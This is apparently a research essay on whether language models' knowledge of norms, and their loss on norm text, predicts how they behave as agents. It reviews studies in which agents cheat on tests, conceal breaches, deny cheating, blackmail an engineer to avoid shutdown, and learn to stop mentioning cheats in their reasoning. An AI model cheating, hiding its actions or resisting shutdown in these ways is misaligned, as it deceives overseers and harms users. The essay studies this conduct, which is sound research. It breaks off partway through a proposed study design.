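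An agent that sees somebody cheat still knows the rule, but if the cheat was accepted, the agent may infer that the rule allows cheating. Vaid tested this by changing only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. The agents behaved rather like the drivers who littered more in a dirty parking garage.

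### Agents that break a rule in front of them

Telling agents the rule can test whether ignorance explains their cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges, each under three prompts, and had all 1,518 runs audited. The first prompt didn't mention cheating. The second told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest also listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

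Cheating fell from 33.0% with the first prompt to 8.5% with the strictest. This suggests that many agents cheated because they didn't know the rule or hadn't considered it. But the strictest prompt also gave them a reason to comply, since a cheat would now fail, so the reduction can't all be attributed to better information. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest prompt. Ignorance can't explain this, because the rule was in their instructions. In four models, prompts against cheating increased it. Agents also switched from searching the web to probing the testing system, perhaps to evade the ban or because they read it too narrowly.

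*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one run, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model wrote code to reach services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

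A denial is hard to interpret because the model might be hiding a breach it recognises, or it might not count what it did as a breach. The institute warns that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. It thinks the cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable the model is.

What agents write or do before anyone questions them is more informative. Some agents in Shao and colleagues' study mentioned privacy in their reasoning before the final action, then leaked the information anyway. They had noticed that privacy was relevant, so a missed cue can't fully explain these leaks. But mentioning privacy is weaker evidence than writing that the action would violate it.

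Attempts at concealment are stronger evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies a 2026 report on frontier risks, describes 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. By its scoring, agents in 25 of these knowingly went beyond their task and also acted to avoid detection. As in the Mythos case, the concealment is evidence that the agents knew somebody would object. The catalogue leaves out cases in which agents did what their users intended, so it shows that agents sometimes knowingly break rules but not how often.

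### Could the tests create the gap?

A sceptic could reply that the questions are easier than the actions. The question about John tells the model which fact is at issue and who would receive it. The agent has to pick out that fact from a calendar full of meetings while trying to write a good email. On this view, the agent knows the norm and would follow it, but doesn't notice that it applies.

Long records clearly make it harder for some models to recognise the problem. When Shao and colleagues asked only about the kind of sharing involved, Mistral 7B was 94% accurate and Llama 3 8B was 89% accurate. When they had to read the full record of the agent's work, their accuracy fell to 63% and 31%. But GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet answered almost perfectly with the full record, so its length didn't prevent them from recognising the problem once a question pointed to it.

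Reminders provide another test, with mixed results. A general instruction to protect privacy reduced GPT-4's leaks by only about two points, while Kouremetis's strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions, eliminated about three quarters of the cheating. Such a list leaves little for an agent to notice, whereas an agent told to protect privacy still has to work out that a lunch with a recruiter is private. The difference fits the view that missed cues explain a good deal of the gap between stating norms and following them, but it is only suggestive because the models, norms and penalties differed too.

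Even if a model breaks a norm because it missed a cue, its knowledge of the norm didn't ensure that it would comply. Following a norm includes noticing when it applies. A human assistant who tells John's manager about the recruiter because it didn't occur to her to keep quiet has still broken the norm, and John may still lose his job. The reason for the breach matters more for finding a remedy, because a reminder may help an agent that overlooks a norm but will do little for one that hides its breach.

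The sceptic has a better case against some of the cheating tests, because their rules can be specific to testing. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information that the evaluators didn't intend it to use and that wouldn't be available in the realistic setting. Looking up a known fix online is good practice for an engineer at work, but it may count as cheating when an agent does it in a test. Hacking challenges are especially awkward because the agent has to break into one system but leave the one next to it alone. Unless somebody states that boundary, an agent could cross it without breaking any norm that people would recognise outside the test.

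High cheating rates on hacking challenges are therefore weak evidence that a model would be dishonest in an office. Deleting a file that another team is using is much better evidence, because it would be wrong in any workplace. The PrivacyLens cases are also much better evidence, because the norm against telling a manager about an employee's job search comes from ordinary life rather than from the test.

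## Can training change conduct while norm knowledge stays the same?

Training can greatly change how a model behaves, apparently without much change in its knowledge of norms. There is direct evidence that behavior changes, but the evidence that knowledge stays the same is weaker and comes mostly from how little training is needed to change behavior and from what models write while they misbehave.

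Training experiments test the link between loss and conduct better than correlations across models do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ in their developers, data and design, and any of these might explain why one cheats more than the other. In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one base model differently. The copies start with the same loss on advice columns, court judgments and all other text, so that loss can't explain any difference in how they later behave.

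The finished copies could still differ in loss, but a large change in conduct may change the loss only slightly. Suppose training raises the share of runs in which an agent follows a norm from 35% to 81%. On a record of an agent following that norm, this lowers the loss by log₂(0.81/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, at the point where the agent makes its choice. The loss on the whole record might be several thousand bits.

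### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the retrained model gave them about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans.

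In the study's most informative comparison, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but to a user who had requested it for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broad misconduct, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The two sets of examples differed in whether the assistant was wronging the user, and training on them could hardly have had such different effects unless the model already represented that difference.

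The 6,000 coding examples are also unlikely to have erased what GPT-4o learned about norms in pretraining. An ethics exam might not show this, because a model that says AIs should enslave humans might also give bad answers there. It may still know the norms but no longer be inclined to show it. Asking the model what most people would think of an act would be a better test than asking for its own opinion. The 20% figure is similarly limited, because it measures the model's answers to questions, and an agent's actions might differ.

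In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow training examples equally well but stayed better aligned on other subjects. They found no strong cases. Low loss on the narrow examples therefore came with misconduct on other subjects, which is unsurprising when the examples themselves show misconduct.

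The narrow training did more damage on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues could predict some of this variation in how well aligned the answers were from the models' internal activity, recorded before that training while the models read only the test questions. This worked for both the pretrained model and the version already trained to follow instructions, so pretraining seems to influence later conduct. But the predictions relied on information about particular questions, which one average loss for a whole body of text can't supply.

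### Which texts stopped Claude from blackmailing people

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried instead to remove misconduct. They used fictional tests that tempt an agent to act unethically in pursuit of its goal. In one, the agent has access to emails about a plan to shut it down and learns that Kyle, who is responsible for the shutdown, is having an affair. The agent can threaten to expose him. The other two offer a chance to sabotage research or to frame somebody for a crime.

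Models that chose blackmail often gave their reasons first. One wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and called it an ethical grey area, but decided that its goal was more important. It recognised the norm, although it understated how serious the breach would be.

In a version of the sabotage test about cancer research, changing only the AI's name from Claude to something else also made Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave much more often. The model's parameters were identical in both cases, so its loss on any fixed text was too. This may be the cleanest evidence that conduct can vary while knowledge and loss stay the same.

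Kutasov and colleagues think the problem was a gap in the model's safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models used ordinary chats in which the assistant had no tools. When given an unfamiliar task as an agent, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. This is a problem for Harry Law's claim that a model's most likely output reflects human norms when nobody is steering it elsewhere, because human writing also includes many stories about treacherous machines that a model can draw on.

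To reduce the misconduct, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. They then tried other texts. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across the three tests.

| Training text | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
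| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row removed only about a third of the misconduct, even though the assistant did the right thing in every one. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and obligations worked much better. The researchers had the model write these answers with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training.

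Training on the advice chats in the last row worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about temptations like those in the tests. In these chats, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only advises, so the model never practises resisting temptation as an agent. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misconduct was 19% when the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

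Three million tokens, roughly the length of 25 novels, is far too little to have introduced Claude to the idea that blackmail is wrong, which must have appeared many times in its pretraining data. The training more likely changed how the model used its existing knowledge, much as 84 pairs of stories were enough to shift Mistral-7B's likelihoods.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions about the assistant's role to safety-training chats, but kept the users' requests the same. Conduct in the three tests improved slightly but significantly faster than with the plain chats, although the tool descriptions contain nothing about right and wrong.

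### Improving the test score or improving the model

Training on temptations like those in the tests mostly improved results on those tests, and did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit of a wider range of behaviour. Training on advice did better in the audit as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on artificial temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so its low blackmail rate was not evidence that it would behave well elsewhere.

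Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Both kinds of text resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a large, carefully made set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model less harmful.

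This is good evidence for part of Law's view, since it shows that reading can change what a model does as an agent. But ordinary norm text may not have the same effect. The researchers had language models write these documents to describe the character they wanted, and the stories narrated an AI's reasons for acting well. Court judgments and advice columns rarely describe an AI's character or its reasons for acting well.

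Among the models trained on such documents, better recall of the constitution correlated strongly with better results on the blackmail test. This is the best evidence in these experiments that knowledge and conduct improve together. But larger training sets could improve both without better recall causing better behaviour. Remembering what Anthropic wants from Claude is also different from knowing how people in general judge blackmail. And reinforcement learning improved recall of the constitution without improving the models' answers to open-ended questions about their values.

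Anthropic's later assessment was less optimistic. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. This assessment is consistent with the results from May, which showed that some training texts generalise much better than others, but it suggests that a developer can't assume a particular text will generalise well.

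Teaching a model the principles before training it to follow them may improve the results. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in May 2026 that teaching models their specification, a description of how they should behave, made later alignment training generalise better.

### Adding and removing text about AI

Pretraining experiments provide a more controlled test of whether training text affects behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second had most text about AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

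The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Some scenarios came from articles and others from a textbook. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook scenarios, so the textbook scenarios test whether the effect carries over.

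| What the base model read about AI | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AIs had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios, unlike the small effect of the documents about bad AIs. Adding text only during the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit. The changes to pretraining lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points, so choices could change greatly with little loss of general ability.

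All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary-text model, so models don't simply come to behave like the characters in their training text. Training on text about misconduct may make misconduct easier for later training to identify and discourage.

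These scenarios measure conduct only indirectly. A base model choosing between two written options is predicting what an AI assistant would do, and the documents added to what it had read about how AI assistants behave. The model may have learned a new descriptive norm for AIs, in the terms Cialdini and colleagues used for littering, and may already have known which choice people would approve of.

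OpenAI's experiment with three copies of one model, described earlier, used the same kind of documents and found no significant difference between the copies' average conduct as agents. The agent tests included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that an agent could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on documents about good AIs was the best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs, but the worst on a test of checking long documents. The three copies had similar scores on science questions and programming problems, so differences in ability did not mask an effect.

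In the chat tests, both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the copy trained on none, even when the documents were about bad AIs. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misconduct of any kind made the subject more prominent for the model. If so, the choices the AIs made in those documents would matter less.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results seem to conflict on whether training on documents improves conduct. Later training probably explains the difference better than the amount of text does, since Anthropic significantly reduced misconduct with only 14 million tokens of stories, while OpenAI used about 340 million tokens. After the stories, Anthropic trained only on general chat transcripts. OpenAI put its copies through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and deliberately left out safety training. In a separate experiment, the improvement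 from Anthropic's documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. The effect of such documents may therefore fade unless later training supports it. The results agree where the tests were most alike. On a version of the blackmail scenario, OpenAI's copy trained on text about good AIs did better than the copy trained on text about bad ones.

All of these experiments changed the text about AI that models were trained on. They don't show whether training a model on more court judgments or etiquette guides would make it behave better as an agent.

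### When training changes the words and not the deed

Google found that one model wrote less about cheating while apparently cheating more. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

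*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

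If those features are a fair guide to the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. On the same scale, cheats the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. The penalty therefore changed what the model wrote about cheating much more than it reduced the cheating.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the system that applied the penalty, and the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model in the other run stopped mentioning cheating. It is less clear that the penalty caused the increase in cheating, because models often learn to cheat more during reinforcement learning even without such a penalty.

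A researcher who judged this model by its words would have concluded that it was becoming more honest. The result also makes it harder to tell from an agent's writing whether it knew it was breaking a rule. When an agent writes that an action is forbidden and then does it, we can infer that it recognised the norm, but when it writes nothing, it may have missed the norm or been trained not to mention such things. Silence is also becoming harder to interpret because, as Lindsey reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

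### What post-training does to loss

Post-training usually raises a model's loss on ordinary text. Pretraining has already adjusted the model to predict such text as well as it can, so pushing the model towards any other goal tends to make those predictions worse. The formula that Shapira and colleagues used for reward training shows which texts are affected. For a text y with reward r(y), it implies

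loss after − loss before = log₂ Z − r(y) / (β ln 2)

where the losses are totals in bits, β sets how strongly training holds the model near the base model, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Texts with a high reward become easier to predict, and texts with a low reward become harder. Training a model to avoid cruelty should therefore raise its loss on novels with cruel characters, even if it understands them as well as before. Leteno and colleagues saw this effect when they trained Mistral-7B to prefer moral actions.

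Post-training can also raise loss just by making a model more confident. Suppose writers continue a sentence in one of three ways, 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, and a base model predicts exactly that. Its average loss is 1.5 bits. If post-training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, they become about 67%, 17% and 17%. The model still ranks the continuations correctly, but its loss rises by almost 6%, to 1.58 bits. By comparison, GPT-4.5's pretraining loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's.

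The format of the test text is another problem. Post-training mostly uses conversations, with markers that show who is speaking, so a bare page from a court judgment is unlike most of that training text. If a researcher adds the markers, the model may predict a helpful reply and assign a low probability to a judge's next sentence. Either choice affects the loss, possibly more for one developer's model than for another's.

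Raw loss is therefore a poor way to compare what post-trained models know about norms, and a worse way to compare their conduct. An assistant could easily behave better than another and still have higher loss on crime novels, because its developers trained it harder against crime. Comparing one model's loss before and after post-training is more useful, because it shows which kinds of text the training made more or less probable. But if loss rises on text about quarrels between neighbours, the model may have forgotten how people quarrel, or it may only have learned not to quarrel itself.

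Researchers can avoid these problems by measuring the base model instead, as Huang and colleagues did. But then every assistant built from that base gets the same score, whether its developers trained it to give good advice or to slip security holes into people's code.

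## What would measure norm understanding better, and how could loss be tested fairly?

The most direct way to find out whether a model follows the norms it knows is a paired test like PrivacyLens, in which models answered questions about John's job search and also wrote the email to his manager. Paired tests require far more resources than measuring loss, and they share several weaknesses with other tests of behaviour.

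| Measure | What it observes | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only loss | The probability a model gives to people's verdicts | Very low, with nothing to mark | Mixes accuracy with confidence, and leaves conduct out |
| Questions about norms | What a model says when asked | Low once somebody has written the questions | The question points out the norm, and the answers may be in the training data |
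| Graded reasoning | Which considerations a model raises and how it weighs them | High if experts write the criteria, as 53 did for MoReBench | Long answers, badly worded criteria and mistaken graders all change the score |
| Paired tests | An answer and an action in the same case | High, because each case needs simulated tools and a grader | The model may recognise the test, and the question may be easier than the task |
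| Long agent tasks | Conduct over many steps, with nobody asking about the norm | Highest | Records are hard to grade, and a breach may come from ignorance or from indifference |

A developer who wants to know whether an assistant will keep a user's secrets needs one of the last two. Base models aren't yet much use as agents, so researchers studying them mostly have to rely on the first two.

### Telling competence from imitation

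A model can give a good answer to a moral question because it has worked out which facts matter, or because its training text contained a similar question and answer. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) calls this the facsimile problem. It distinguishes moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations.

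UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, describes the tests researchers want. Some would use new cases in which the answer a model predicts people want is wrong. Others would repeat a case in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Researchers would also vary both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

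*Moral evaluations*, a Stanford course page by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a matched pair of cases. A couple want a child, the husband is infertile, and his father agrees to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's consent and full disclosure. A model that reacts only to the unusual family relationships will probably condemn both.

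A commenter on the course page asks whether anybody could prove moral competence in people by the standard the researchers set for models. The objection is fair, since nobody can inspect a person's real reasons either, but the proposed tests don't require inspecting reasons. They check whether a model still answers well when a case is unlike those in its training text, and a developer needs to know that whether or not "competence" is the right word.

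Most existing tests don't go this far. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and concluded that the field gives too much weight to whether a model's verdict is correct. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed scoring five separate skills, including picking out the morally relevant features of a case and recognising when information is missing.

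A model can have some of those skills and lack others. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey by a research group on machine intelligence and normative theory, describes two experiments from the 2025 study. On standard ethical cases, GPT-4o scored significantly higher than non-expert people on four of the five skills. The second experiment used new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. On these, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at finding the relevant features.

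The survey concludes that models have learned the outputs of moral reasoning without the process. That conclusion is too strong for current models, since most of the evidence comes from 2025 or earlier. The result is still a good reason to distrust tidy cases, in which the writer has already decided what to mention.

### Adding noise to a thousand moral cases

A newer test from some of the same researchers gives a more favourable picture. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reasoned that if a detail doesn't matter morally, adding it shouldn't change which features a model considers relevant. Their test, MORPH-1K, works in four steps:

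1. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 short cases about concerns such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from friendships to public institutions. The researchers kept a balanced set of 1,000.
2. They made noisy versions of each case. Some put an unrelated story, cheerful, sad or neutral, before the case. Others added irrelevant details to the case itself or placed it after an unrelated chat.
3. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of every version, three times each.
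4. A program compared each model's lists for the clean and noisy versions, using a fixed model that turns a piece of text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

For each feature on list A, the program finds the most similar feature on list B, then averages:

similarity of A to B = (1/number of features in A) × Σ (highest similarity between feature a and any feature in B)

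It also does this in the other direction, because one list may be longer. Suppose a model's clean list for a littering case has three features, and its noisy list has the same three plus "it was raining". The clean list has a similarity of 1 to the noisy list. If the closest match for "it was raining" in the clean list scores 0.6, the noisy list has a similarity of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6)/4, or 0.9, to the clean list.

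Even lists for unrelated cases have some similarity, so the researchers calculated a floor for each model by comparing its lists for randomly paired cases. The floors ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The models' average scores on the noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and every model stayed at least 0.16 above its floor. In several conditions, a much weaker model with half a billion parameters scored near or below the average floor of 0.61, so the measure can detect failure.

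The measure is also lenient, though, as the littering example shows. A model that adds one irrelevant feature to every three relevant ones can score 0.9, which is higher than any of the eight models' averages. Those averages might therefore reflect harmless rewording or some features that don't belong. The noise did significantly change how many features most models listed. Researchers could get a useful ceiling for the score by comparing two sets of answers to the same clean case.

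Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability isn't enough, since a model could give the same vague list for every case. Comparing scores with the floor should expose such a model, because its lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar. The comparison wouldn't expose a model that consistently picks the wrong features of each case. The researchers rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on clean cases.

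A model might also list the same features after a sad story but weigh them differently, and so reach a different verdict. The unrelated stories came from an experiment by Shaw and colleagues, and Zhu and Lazar cite its finding that emotional distractions can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%. Kilov and colleagues also warn that their results don't show how a model would act.

The approach might also work with loss. Researchers could add the same noise to a case and measure how much a base model's probability for each verdict changes. The model wouldn't need to write a list.

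### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it behaves in ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

Recent models are good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of chats and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had twelve models judge which records came from tests. If one record of each kind were picked at random, a model would rate the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Among the closed models, each company's newest did best.

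Base models can also tell tests from real use to some extent. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of two base models to partly separate test prompts from real ones. The six post-trained models they studied showed the same internal difference, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model recognized a test, so reading a model's responses is a poor way to find out whether it did.

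Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of whether it can finish the job might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

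This may explain a result with Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts agents to take a forbidden shortcut, and added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line therefore revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

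Anthropic's own audits suggest that the problem is common in its newest models. The company found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Cheema criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether this awareness made the choices better or worse. Without that information, it is hard to know whether a low rate of misconduct in a test, such as Fable 5.2's 4.1% on Gray Swan's tracker, understates or overstates the true rate. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

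The best remedy is probably to compare tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but only companies with many users have such records. This problem affects loss much less, because the model predicts words that somebody else wrote and takes no action of its own.

### Leaked answers and mistaken graders

Models have been trained on most of the well-known moral dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them. New cases also quickly lose their value as tests. The sperm-donation case is now on a university website, where developers can collect it to train the next models. A procedure that generates new cases, as in MORPH-1K, stays useful longer than any fixed set.

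Grading is a problem for every measure in the table that relies on free-form answers or actions. Having people read every response is too slow and expensive, so researchers usually have a language model do the grading. *Beyond Case Law*, a 2026 study of questions about statutes, checked such a grader against people who had the official answers. The grader and the people agreed in 88.3% of cases. In 10.8% of cases the grader rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected. As a result, the grader gave the model a score of 62%, while people would have given it 72%.

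Running a grader twice won't reveal an error like this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) cites large-scale tests in which graders agreed with their own earlier judgements at a rate above 0.95 but were still systematically biased.

False alarms matter most for well-behaved models. Suppose an agent breaks a norm in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 85% of breaches but also flags 3% of clean runs. The reported rate is

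0.85 × 1% + 0.03 × 99% ≈ 3.8%

Nearly four in five of the flagged runs are false alarms. A second agent that never breaks the norm would have a reported rate of 3%, so the test would barely distinguish the two agents. Having people check every flagged run removes most false alarms, but people also make mistakes. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

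Long records are the hardest to grade. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models' judgments of coding agents' records with those of human annotators. The models agreed well with people about simple matters like which files an agent had read, but struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions from start to finish. An audit of agents' scores in *OmniStepBench* (2026) found 143 cases where the grader gave credit without evidence, often because it mistook plausible text for completed work. The auditor was also a language model, so it may have missed other cases.

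Kilov and colleagues point to a deeper problem with using models to grade moral answers. A model can't reliably judge whether another has noticed what matters morally unless it can notice this itself, and that is the ability being tested. They compare this kind of grading to having "the students mark each other's homework". Their own test avoids the problem by comparing a model only with itself.

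### Norms on which reasonable people differ

Human graders don't always supply a right answer either. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal problems, the highest and lowest marks that human reviewers gave the same solution differed by 23.9 points on average. A model grader gave almost the same average mark as the reviewers. But its marks for whether a solution reached the correct result followed human marks less closely when a model had written the solution (a correlation of 0.62) than when a person had (0.76). A model grader can therefore resemble a typical reviewer overall and still be less reliable on model-written solutions, which are the ones researchers want it to mark.

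People usually disagree more about morality than about German law. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people differ too much for a test to assume a single correct verdict, and would score whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent. Haas and colleagues want separate tests for different cultures. Both proposals make sense for advice, which can set out several views, but an agent has to choose one action. Tests of conduct should probably focus on norms with broad support, such as not telling a manager about an employee's job search. For disputed norms, researchers could check whether the agent notices the dispute and asks the user before acting.

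Measuring loss doesn't require anyone to choose the right verdict, but only because loss rewards a model for predicting how people's opinions divide.

### What loss still does well

Loss requires the fewest resources of any measure in the table, and researchers can compute it on last week's court judgments and for base models that can't follow instructions.

Loss on the verdict also changes smoothly. Suppose a model choosing between two verdicts raises its probability for the right one from 10% to 40%. It still picks the wrong one, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on the verdict falls from 3.3 bits to 1.3. A developer comparing saved copies of a model during pretraining could see this improvement long before it affected the model's answers.

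The largest recent study to compare models with people using loss gives another reason to measure loss before post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments and measured models' loss on them. Base models almost always predicted the responses better than the assistants built from them. The gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations for Alibaba's Qwen2 models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5, even though the base models had improved. Post-training also made the models' top predictions less accurate, so greater confidence wasn't the only reason for the gap.

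### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested whether loss on norm text predicts conduct across many models. Binz and colleagues had matched pairs of base and post-trained models but didn't test whether the post-trained models followed norms. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also used matched pairs, but it examined the models' internal activity rather than their conduct. It found that base models already separate moral concerns such as care and fairness, and that post-training rearranges this structure. *Alignment Pretraining* connected training text to models' later choices, but the text was about AI.

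The missing study would need four sets of measurements:

1. **Loss on norm text.** Researchers would measure each base model's bits per character on judgments, advice columns and etiquette guides published after the newest model's training data ends. They should record the verdict-only loss separately.
2. **Loss on ordinary text.** This text should match the norm text in date and style. Advice columns about gardening, for example, could be matched with advice columns about family quarrels.
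3. **Conduct.** The post-trained versions would go through paired tests like the one about John, including cases where sharing the information is fine, so that an agent can't score well by withholding everything. The score is the share of runs in which the agent does what the norm requires.
4. **Answers.** Each assistant would also answer questions about the same cases. If a hundred questions predict conduct better than loss does, there is little reason to use loss for this purpose once an assistant exists.

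Released assistants differ in their post-training, which could hide an effect of the base model. The researchers should therefore also give every base model the same post-training and test the resulting models.

The second measurement is there because better models tend to have lower loss on everything. If N is loss on norm text, O is loss on ordinary text and C is the conduct score, the partial correlation gives the relationship between N and C among models with the same O:

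r(N,C | O) = [r(N,C) − r(N,O) × r(O,C)] / √[(1 − r(N,O)²) × (1 − r(O,C)²)]

Suppose that both losses have a correlation of −0.6 with conduct, so that models with lower loss behave better, and a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Then

r(N,C | O) = [−0.6 − 0.95 × (−0.6)] / √(0.0975 × 0.64) = −0.03 / 0.25 = −0.12

On its own, loss on norm text seems to account for 36% of the variation in conduct. After controlling for loss on ordinary text, it accounts for only about 1.4% of the remaining variation. A researcher who reported only the −0.6 correlation could easily mistake general ability for an understanding of norms. The 0.95 correlation between the two losses is an assumption, but it is plausible because Ivanov found that models with low loss on one kind of text had low loss on the others.

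The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last column gives roughly how many independent models a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

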